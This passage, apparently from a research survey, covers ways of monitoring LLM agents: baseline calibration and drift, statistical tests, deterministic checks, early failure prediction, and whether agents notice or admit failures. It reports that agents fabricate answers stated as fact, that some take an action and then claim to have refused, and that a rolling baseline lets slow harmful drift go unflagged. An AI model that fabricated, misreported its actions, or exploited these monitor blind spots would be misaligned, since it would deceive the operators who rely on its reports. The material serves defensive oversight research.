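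### Moving a monitor to another agent

Dubey's experiments show how badly a monitor can perform with the wrong baseline. Dubey calibrated the accumulating monitor on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, a similarly sized model from Meta. The tasks, tools and plan for planting faults were the same.

| Baseline from | Agent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.527 |
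| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.885 |

With the Qwen baseline, the monitor was barely better than chance at detecting Llama's failures and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It did well once it had the right baseline, so the mismatch caused the poor results. The cause is less clear for a move from Qwen2.5 7B to the smaller Qwen2.5 3B. The monitor fell to chance there too, but recalibration raised its AUROC to only 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect even with the right baseline.

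A baseline can fail even when it comes from runs with the same settings. In Dubey's runs at a high temperature, which makes output more random, the false-alarm rate was 36%. Dubey doesn't isolate the cause. A likely cause is that healthy runs at a high temperature vary widely, so a small sample of them is a poor guide to how high a healthy score can go.

A monitor can also still rank runs correctly after its threshold has become useless. Suppose three healthy runs have peak scores of 1, 2 and 3, two failing runs have peaks of 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3.5. If every score is 3 points higher in a new deployment, all three healthy runs set off the alarm. If every score is 3 points lower, neither failing run does. AUROC is 1 in all three situations, because both failing runs always score higher than every healthy run.

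Dubey's monitor showed this pattern on AFTraj-2K. It ranked runs fairly well (AUROC 0.745) but caught only 4.8% of failures, partly because most runs ended soon after onset. AFTraj-2K comes from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and contains about 2,300 runs from three agent frameworks, on tasks in mathematics, coding, web research and general problem solving. Dubey used the 1,882 runs with at least four steps.

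The AUROC may be higher than an ordinary company would get, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that a judge model found out of line with its goal. An ordinary company's healthy runs include many failed calls and detours, which would make them harder to tell from failing ones.

Other kinds of monitor have the same weakness. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two language models that classify network traffic still gave the right label for 77–78% of the traffic in a new dataset, but their confidence had changed. A threshold set on the old dataset should have let the right label through about 90% of the time, but it never let it through on the new data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, uses the term "calibration transfer"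 for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate when ordinary traffic changes.

A trained judge model may transfer better to new data. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on AFTraj-2K to identify the decisive mistake during a run. On Who&When, an outside collection, it identified the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, Who&When contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from this test whether the model's false-alarm rate would stay as low on outside data as it was on AFTraj-2K (2.4%).

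Some checks need no baseline. Dubey used one that recomputes an agent's reported total from its tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every required call. Dubey moved these checks from Qwen to Llama without adjusting them. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms, though there were only 10 healthy runs.

### What changes while an agent is in use

A baseline can go out of date even if nobody replaces the agent. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether test results stay valid over time. They call this loss of validity "evidence decay" and identify three recurring sources of change: memory and retrieved context, tools, and the environment or workload.

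Many agents save notes from earlier runs and retrieve them later. *GLOVE* (2026) points out that a note can match past experience and still be wrong today, so an agent can't find the error by checking whether its notes agree with one another. In the storage clean-up, a note giving the old location of "exports" would have agreed with every earlier run. Some changes that make notes outdated are easy to see because the same action now produces a different result. Others show up only in later feedback, such as customer complaints about a procedure that still runs without errors.

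Accurate notes can cause trouble too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether memories from an unrelated personal context make an agent use its tools worse. The researchers compared biased memories with neutral ones to separate the effect of the bias from the effect of having any memories. Biased memories led to more degraded tool calls in every model tested, with a difference of 63 percentage points in one setting with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A monitor's baseline from the agent's first week, when its memory was nearly empty, doesn't show what normal work looks like once its memory is full.

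Tools change when their makers rename a field, alter a format or withdraw a function. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "schema drift" and warns that it invalidates an agent's stored examples of how to call a tool. It adds that developers rarely track which version each example belongs to. A renamed field usually produces an error message, which a monitor can count. A change in what a field means is harder to detect. If a finance tool starts reporting amounts in thousands, every call still succeeds, but the amounts in the agent's reports are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

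The workload may change with the calendar. An accounting agent that handles invoices all year starts handling tax returns as well in January, and its runs become longer and use different tools. The whole month would look anomalous against a baseline from the autumn.

The model and the harness can change as well, and Anthropic documented such a case in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in March and April 2026 to three of its own changes:

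| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March | A bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less | A 3% drop in one of Anthropic's later tests |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked patchy. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product. An unrelated display change hid the idle-session bug in most sessions during staff testing. A single baseline for all users would also have made the problems hard to detect, because it would have averaged the affected sessions with the healthy ones.

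### Testing whether two samples differ

An operator who suspects a shift can compare a sample of recent runs with a sample from the baseline. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For each value x, it takes the share of each sample that is at or below x, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose these are the numbers of tool calls in ten runs from last month and ten from this week:

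- Last month: 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12
- This week: 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15

Six of last month's ten runs needed six calls or fewer, compared with one of this week's ten. The gap at six calls is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. No other number of calls gives a larger gap, so D is 0.5.

That looks like a big difference, but two samples of ten from the same distribution would differ at least this much about one time in six. For larger samples of sizes n and m, the usual 5% threshold is approximately

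D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 100 runs in each sample, the threshold is 0.19, and a gap of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a shift. With 10,000 in each, the threshold falls to 0.02, so the test would flag a change that affects only 2% of runs. A company with a lot of traffic will find statistically significant shifts all the time, most of them too small to matter, so it should also decide in advance how large a gap is worth investigating.

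Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed and an operator runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that this also affects ADWIN, a popular detector that adjusts how much past data it compares. ADWIN limits false alarms within one window of data, but they accumulate as more data arrive. The paper proposes a monitor that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This suits an agent that works all year better, but the monitor tracks whether a model's stated probabilities stay accurate, so an operator would have to adapt it to an agent's behaviour.

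### The same answers by a different route

The choice of measurement matters more than the choice of test. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of a bank's agent that approves 73% of credit applications this month, as it did last month. A test on final outputs could miss that the agent is now approving applications for different reasons, which a dishonest applicant could exploit. For example, it might have stopped checking payslips and started trusting the income that applicants state. The approval rate would stay the same until applicants noticed.

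A test on the agent's actions could reveal this, because the agent would look up fewer payslips. There is some evidence of this kind from Claude Code. According to InfoQ (2026), a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but it describes similar symptoms. Any company that keeps telemetry could count how often its agent reads a file before changing it.

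Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the agent's written reasoning instead. They convert the reasoning in each approved test run into a list of numbers and average the lists into a reference they call the "Golden Path". They then average the latest production runs in the same way and measure the angle between the two averages:

D = 1 − cos(angle between the averages)

If the two averages point in the same direction, D is 0. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that the method depends on reasoning text that may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

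They also found that the threshold comes out too low if it is set by splitting the approved runs into two halves and measuring how much the halves differ by chance. For the most important agents, the Golden Path comes from 500 approved runs and the production average from 100, and an average over 100 runs is noisier than one over the 250 in each half. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in production, but only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in the split. In their simulation, this threshold flagged healthy agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs fixed the problem.

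With the corrected threshold, the method flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used artificial numbers in place of real reasoning and made the drift large.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Normal behaviour changes, so it seems sensible to keep updating the baseline. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling baseline, which covers only a recent period, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. But if behaviour becomes harmful slowly enough, it can become part of the rolling baseline and be treated as normal.

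Suppose an agent opens an average of 10 customer records per request, and the monitor raises an alarm when a week's average is more than 3 above the baseline. The agent then starts to open more records than it needs, adding 0.5 to the average each week. With a fixed baseline of 10, the monitor raises an alarm in week 7, when the average reaches 13.5. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous four weeks, it rises along with the agent's weekly average. The gap between the two settles at 1.25, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even after 40 weeks, when the agent is opening an average of 30 records per request.

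Suppose instead that the company adds a second database, so that each request legitimately needs 14 records. The fixed baseline then triggers an alarm every week. The rolling baseline triggers one only in the first week, when the gap is 4. The next week's baseline is 11, so the gap no longer exceeds 3.

| Change | Fixed baseline | Four-week rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rise of 0.5 a week | Alarm from week 7 | No alarm |
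| Legitimate jump from 10 to 14 | Alarm every week | One alarm |

A longer window helps to some extent. If a measurement rises by r each week and the baseline averages the previous w weeks, the gap settles at

gap = r × (w + 1) / 2

With a limit of 3, a four-week window misses any steady rise of up to 1.2 a week, and a twelve-week window misses any steady rise of up to about 0.46 a week. The twelve-week window would only just catch the agent in the example. Because shorter windows miss faster rises, AWS's advice leaves the agents that change most often with the least protection against slow drift.

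Keeping a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline avoids much of the dilemma. When the company adds the second database, both trigger an alarm in the same week, which points to a sudden change, and an engineer can look up what happened that week. When the agent gradually opens more records, only the fixed reference triggers an alarm, which points to drift. Someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends reassessing the system when a shift is detected, which may mean collecting a new representative sample. It also recommends giving every change to the reference a version number. Old versions are useful because a series of small, individually reasonable updates can add up to a large change that nobody approved.

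The alternative is to recalibrate after each known change, such as a new model, prompt or tool. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a strict version for banks. When the provider releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent, discards the Golden Path and builds a new one, and staff read at least 10% of the new reasoning samples. Recalibrating would have prevented the 75% false-alarm rate that Dubey found after switching models. But it doesn't address slow drift or changes that a provider doesn't announce, so the operator would still need a fixed reference and regular test tasks.

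Recalibration also needs enough healthy runs. Fitting Dubey's monitor takes under two seconds, but someone must first collect the runs and confirm that they are healthy. Dubey treats 15 runs as the minimum for a baseline, which is too few for a false-alarm budget of 5%. Even if the threshold is set at the highest peak from 15 healthy runs, the next healthy run has a 1 in 16 chance of exceeding it, or about 6%. A budget of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and a budget of 1% needs at least 99. AWS suggests collecting data for two to four weeks. The operator has no reliable baseline during that time and should watch the agent more closely.

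If the agent has already gone wrong, recalibration can make matters worse by recording the bad behaviour as normal. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studied a related case, using a monitor that looks for signs that further training is making a model misaligned. The monitor was calibrated on models that started out well behaved, and it failed to detect the problem in models that were misaligned before the training began. Recalibrating it did not restore a useful balance between false alarms and missed warnings.

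## Checking results against expectations

An agent or monitor can compare a result with what the agent or its tool should have produced. This check doesn't need a baseline, which takes time to collect and goes out of date. If a weather service reports a temperature of 400 °C, the figure is wrong whatever the agent's past runs looked like. A contradiction like this is the most direct warning sign because it points to a particular result.

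### Stating the expectation first

The agent writes down what it expects to happen, acts, compares the result with its prediction, and works out what any mismatch means. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a planning method for robots, follows this procedure. The agent attaches a condition to each planned movement. If it has glued two blocks together and lifts one, it expects the other to rise too. If the blocks come apart, the plan stops by default. The agent can then revise the plan, gather more information or change its model of how the glue behaves. Lifting the block again would probably fail the same way.

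In the storage clean-up, the agent could have written "every file in this folder is more than a year old" before it listed the folder at 10:08. The recent files in the listing would then have contradicted that statement, and the agent would have found them harder to explain away. When an expectation is written down, the harness can also compare it with the result without using a language model.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being in the wrong folder, and that fresh files turn up in 80% of wrong folders but only 5% of right ones. After the listing, the chance that the folder is wrong is

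P(wrong | fresh files) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

A 64% chance of being in the wrong folder is a good reason not to delete anything. But the expectation has to be specific. If the agent had only expected the folder to contain files, it would have learned almost nothing from the listing, because nearly every folder contains some.

Agents often treat a mismatch as an error to retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in its history, and that the right response depends on the kind of error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give a monitor these rules:

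| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Timeout or locked database | Retry once or twice, then switch to another source or report the problem |
| Permission denied | Don't retry; use another source or report that the data is unavailable |
| Not found | Look up the correct name |
| Malformed or incomplete data | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |

A timeout gives little evidence about whether the agent understands its task, but a missing folder suggests that its information about the storage is out of date. *PreFlect* (2026) has the agent identify why its plan no longer works before it makes a new one. If a colleague moved "exports", the agent needs the new location, but if a colleague deleted it, there is nothing left to clean up. The agent couldn't tell which had happened by sending six identical requests.

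Agents can correct mistaken beliefs when the environment gives them clear feedback. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examines people and language models playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, the models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. Human players corrected 11 of 15. The models' rate probably overstates how often they correct mistakes in general, because a run that never corrects an important mistake is less likely to succeed.

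### Four checks that a program can run

Some expectations are so basic that a program can test them in every run. These checks are deterministic, meaning they always give the same result on the same data. For example, an agent might have to fetch the bills from four hotels and report the total. If the bills are £120, £75, £240 and £90, the correct answer is £525.

| Check | A failure it would catch |
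|---|---|
| Does the tool's result have a permitted form? | The tool should return an amount but returns "Service under maintenance" |
| Does the stated total follow from the data received? | The agent fetches all four bills and reports £552 |
| Did the agent make every required call? | The agent fetches three bills and reports £435 |
| Did the run finish? | The last step is a tool call, with no answer after it |

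The maintenance message comes from *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which says that agents often mistake such replies for correct answers. The toolkit uses a language model to review each tool result. This should work even for tools whose replies have no fixed format, but it adds a model call, and the reviewing model can also make mistakes.

Dubey compared deterministic checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs. The "coverage check" in the table is the one for required calls.

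| Runs | Failures caught by the checks | Failures caught with the coverage check added | False alarms from the checks | Failures caught by the monitor | False alarms from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature (0.2) | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| High temperature (0.9) | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

The large gain from the coverage check means that, in over a third of the failures at the normal temperature, the agent skipped a required call and the other checks didn't detect the failure. For example, an agent might add up three hotel bills correctly but never fetch the fourth.

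Dubey wrote the checks after reading failures from the normal-temperature runs, so those results probably overstate how well the checks work. A fairer test used 120 later runs on new tasks, with the checks unchanged. The checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the coverage check, and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. With the coverage check, they caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs in which the agent had made something up.

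The evidence of a low false-alarm rate is much stronger for the check on a result's form, which flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with planted content corruption and 44% of those with looping, but none with any other planted fault. Of the 218 runs it flagged, it caught 215 within one step of the fault's onset, because it can examine a result as soon as it arrives. The check on totals has to wait for the agent's answer.

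These checks suit Dubey's tasks unusually well because each task, unlike a market survey, has a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. Someone also has to write rules for each kind of task and update them when a tool changes.

### What the checks cannot see

If a hotel's bill is £750 and the tool returns £75, all four checks pass. The result has the right form, the total follows from it, the agent has made every call, and the run has finished. Dubey concludes that telemetry alone can't reveal a wrong but plausible value. The monitor needs an outside reference, such as the company's card statement.

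Incomplete data causes the same problem. Kaynar and colleagues planted faults in 2,100 runs of four agents that worked with real files and databases. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received.

They then added a monitor that uses code to check whether reported values appear in the tool results and whether totals add up. A language model also supervises the run once an error appears, and checks whether the final answer addresses the question. Across all faults, the share of runs ending in a fabricated answer (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But when a tool returned incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with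 incomplete data, because it starts working after an error and incomplete data doesn't produce one.

A specific expectation might help here. If the agent had first queried the database for the table's row count, it would have noticed that half the rows were missing.

Asking a language model for an overall verdict is a poor substitute. An early version of the monitor, which only asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated, rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

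A check can also come too late. In the storage clean-up, a check on the final report at 10:40 would have come eight minutes after the deletion. When an action can't be undone, the harness has to make the comparison beforehand, for example by refusing to delete any file that has changed in the past year.

### How an early mistake spreads

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, studied what happens as tasks get longer. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks:

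- keeping account balances up to date
- tracking the value of a variable among distractions
- applying a series of edits to a short text
- following a hidden chain by calling a tool to reveal each next link

A simulator computes the right answer at every step, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. Mittal varied the number of steps and, on the first three tasks, how much of the earlier text the model had access to.

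Success fell sharply as the chains got longer. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, completed every chain of two or four links, 87% of chains of eight and 13% of chains of sixteen. Newer models could probably complete longer chains, since the study used models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it. In long runs, per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal takes this as evidence that agents become more error-prone as they go. But if a step counts as wrong when it builds on an earlier wrong value, accuracy would fall even with a constant rate of new mistakes.

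The balance-keeping task shows why later steps can look normal. Suppose an account holds £430 and the agent writes £340. It then adds a deposit of £50 to get £390 and subtracts a payment of £20 to get £370. Every calculation after the first mistake is correct, and the steps have the same form and length as in a healthy run. A monitor that measures surprise finds nothing unusual, and each balance the agent checks agrees with the one before. Recomputing the balance from the original entries would expose the mistake, which is why Mittal recommends checking individual steps. The study didn't run an anomaly monitor on these failures, but the explanation fits the trouble Dubey's monitor had with wrong documents.

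Shortening the agent's history made its odds of success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds by about 0.64 with the full history and by about 0.50 with a shortened one. Mittal suggests that the agent loses the record of its earlier reasoning. That would also leave it with less to check new results against.

Mittal's projections for real work are less reliable than these measurements. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a 61% success rate per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

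### Whether agents notice bad results

Agents notice errors that a tool reports far more often than errors they have to infer. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In most runs, one tool call returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%. A judge model then checked whether the agent treated the result as a problem in its next message.

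| Tool result | Runs in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The last row shows why an agent's complaints are hard to use as alarms. At these rates, if one result in a hundred were silently wrong, an agent would make about 271 complaints per 1,000 results, and only six would be about wrong values.

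Agents may also notice a problem and fail to fix it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recorded e-commerce workflows. In one example, a user mainly watches local football videos, but a tool describes the user's interest as "blockchain" because one video mentioned it. Ten models received the same history, followed by the correct value, a wrong value or a visible failure, which makes the comparison fairer than in studies where each agent meets the fault at a different moment. Wrong values roughly halved the success rate and did more damage than visible failures.

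Zhang and colleagues found that agents could fail at three points. They might not notice a suspect value, might notice it but not fetch it again, or might fetch the right value but not use it in the answer. Adding a checker made agents notice and refetch suspect values more often, but improved final success only a little.

Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan told agents to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference to detection in the two models tested. The instruction didn't require agents to write down a specific expectation before the call, so the test leaves open whether the full procedure would work better. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't fall when data was incomplete, because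 the agents had obtained those values from a tool and didn't know anything was missing.

It is also unclear how much reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models designed for extended reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. The two results are compatible, since some reasoning gives an agent a chance to question a result, while longer reasoning may go into finding another way to do the task. Kraishan compared only three pairs of models, though, and one of the reasoning models had trouble making tool calls.

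### Whether agents admit that they failed

An agent reports its uncertainty accurately if, of all the answers it calls 90% certain, about 90% are right. Kaynar and colleagues measured something simpler, which is whether an agent that fails to get the right answer admits it or states a wrong one as fact. Their results allow a comparison of how misleading each agent's failures are:

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Share of failures that were fabricated |
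|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right more than three times as often as the smallest Llama model, but when it was wrong, it fabricated an answer about half the time. An operator who relied on agents to report their own failures would therefore miss a larger share of failures from Haiku, one of the better agents, than from the Llama model.

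The fabrication rate also depended on the kind of fault. When the system denied permission, 78% of runs ended in an honest report and 15% in a fabricated answer. Kaynar and colleagues also kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35% when the tool returned incomplete data and 16% when it returned an explicit refusal.

Agents fabricated an answer in 21% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call no more than once, and in 7% when they retried it three or more times. The six retries in the storage clean-up would therefore be a weak sign of fabrication, though they would still suggest that the agent was stuck. The retries themselves may not have reduced fabrication, because faults that lead to repeated retries are also hard to mistake for real data.

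### Whether agents recognise impossible tasks

Agents handle impossible tasks badly, whether the evidence that the task is impossible is available from the start, such as a missing tool, or emerges only during the run. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses the term "trap" for a task whose input looks usable but contains a hidden obstacle.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 impossible tasks by finding the tools that every successful agent had used and removing them. People checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 95% of those were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. The share of impossible tasks they went ahead with ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5 9B). Runs that went ahead used two to five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge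 for) as runs that stopped early.

Some of these runs may have been less wasteful than they seem. The paper also reports how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, and for every model this number equals the number of times it wrongly went ahead. The two counts can't both be right if many of those runs failed, as the token comparison assumes. In a manual check of 100 such answers, the model had produced 91 without using any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised the public test tasks.

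Having a separate planning model decide whether a task was feasible helped considerably. The best pair, with Qwen3.5 122B planning and GPT-OSS 120B carrying out the plan, went ahead with only 2.6% of impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a planner has to list the required tools first, which reveals any that are missing. The 2.6% covers only impossible tasks, so a company would also need to check how often the planner rejects feasible ones.

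*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to measure how often agents act when they should hold back and hold back when they should act. Each pair contains one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. They were about as likely to hold back when an action would change something as when the task only asked for information.

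The models did worst when sources contradicted each other, getting 28% of pairs right, and best when a necessary tool was missing, getting 67% right. When the obstacle emerged during the run, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool result. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in runs that failed without planted obstacles, where agents seldom acted on contradictions in their own context.

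Sometimes an agent recognises the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. Liu and colleagues caught most of these cases by comparing the agent's final message with the log of its tool calls. Operators can run the same check on live agents.

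## Predicting failure from the first part of a run

A company can use records of its agents' failed runs to train a monitor to recognize how failures develop, whereas a one-class monitor learns only what healthy runs look like. A monitor trained on failures has only the steps so far when it checks a new run, so its training has to include partial runs too.

### Turning finished runs into training examples

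A developer cuts each finished run into prefixes: the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole run. Each prefix then gets a label for whether failure follows within a chosen number of steps, the warning horizon H. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, define the label of the prefix that ends at step t as

p_t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

where T is the number of steps in the run. In a failed run of 20 steps with a horizon of 3, the prefixes that end at steps 17 to 20 get a 1 and the first 16 get a 0. Every prefix of a successful run gets a 0. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run gets a 1, even the first step, when nothing may have gone wrong yet.

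The developer trains a scorer on these examples to estimate the probability that a run will fail within H steps. In a new run, the scorer updates its estimate after each step and raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold.

These labels are easy to produce because they require only the outcome and length of each run. But they mark how close a step is to the end of the run and don't show where the failure began. Most of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced began early, so a short horizon would give a 0 to most of the steps after the mistake.

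The choice of horizon affects both lead time and recall. Suppose a company has 100 failed and 100 healthy runs of a coding agent, all 20 steps long, and allows false alarms on 10% of healthy runs. Two signs are informative:

- At step 8, the agent reruns a failing test without changing the code. This happens in 60 failed runs and 5 healthy ones.
- At step 18, the agent starts its final report while a test still fails. This happens in 90 failed runs and 9 other healthy ones.

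With a horizon of 3, the prefix ending at step 8 is always labeled 0, so the scorer learns to ignore the first sign. With a horizon of 12, that prefix is labeled 1 in every failed run. The first sign then precedes failure in 60 of 65 cases (92%) and the second in 90 of 99 (91%), so the first gets the higher score. An alarm on either sign would interrupt 14 healthy runs, which exceeds the budget.

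| Horizon | Alarm at | Recall | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Step 18 | 90% | 2 steps | 9% |
| 12 steps | Step 8 | 60% | 12 steps | 5% |

The longer horizon gives ten more steps to respond but misses 30 more failures. The company should choose the horizon based on how long it needs to step in.

### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard first converts raw logs into typed events. Logs come in many formats, so a language model reads twelve sample steps from each benchmark and proposes rules for extracting seven fields, including the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. Huang and colleagues freeze these rules before training, and the monitor makes no language model calls after that.

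The monitor turns each record into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rare words. A small network then assigns the step to one of 16 event types, or 32 on the largest benchmark. Training shapes these types together with the scorer, without preset meanings, so two different tool calls may share a type if they have similar implications for failure. A recurrent network reads the events in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, so a check at step 1,000 takes no more computation than a check at step 1.

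The monitor's advantage seems to come mostly from full step records and training on outcomes. A version that skipped the event types and used the word frequencies directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher. Memory of the order of events helped on two benchmarks and hurt on the other two.

### Results across benchmarks and horizons

Huang and colleagues used about 62,000 recorded runs from 17 agent implementations and 39 models. The runs came from four benchmarks: WebArena (websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They used four to seven horizons per benchmark, for a total of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon.

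PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than four older methods in all 24 settings. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. A random scorer gets an AUPRC equal to the share of prefixes labelled 1, so 0.5 can be an excellent score when that share is small. Averaged over horizons, the gain over the best older method ranged from 12 points on TerminalBench to 22 on WebArena.

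The next table gives results with the threshold set for a false-alarm budget of 10%. "Run left" is the average share of a failed run that remained after the alarm, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Recall, horizon 3 | Run left, horizon 3 | Recall, unlimited horizon | Run left, unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | over 99% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
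| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

On SkillsBench, the intermediate horizons show most clearly that earlier warnings catch fewer failures. As the horizon increased from 3 to 32, recall fell from 74% to 55%, while the share of the run remaining at the warning rose from 6% to 33%. The false-alarm rate exceeded its budget on τ²-Bench, where it was between 10.8% and 13.1%.

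High recall is of little use if the warnings come too late. One older method, which learns only from successful runs, caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but on average it did so with only 4–8% of the run left.

The lack of tests on new tasks matters most for the unlimited horizon, which looks like the best choice in the table. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. SkillsBench has 89 tasks and 7,666 training runs, or about 86 runs per task, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks agents usually fail. It could then raise an alarm early in a run without any sign of trouble in that run, but it could not do this on a new task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

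### Comparison with a judge model

Huang and colleagues also used a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score 200 prefixes for failure within three steps, without training it on earlier runs. The last column of the table, calculated from the benchmarks' failure rates, gives the approximate AUPRC of a hypothetical detector that could predict when a run was about to end but not whether it would fail.

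| Benchmark | Random scorer | Judge model | PrefixGuard | Detector of endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

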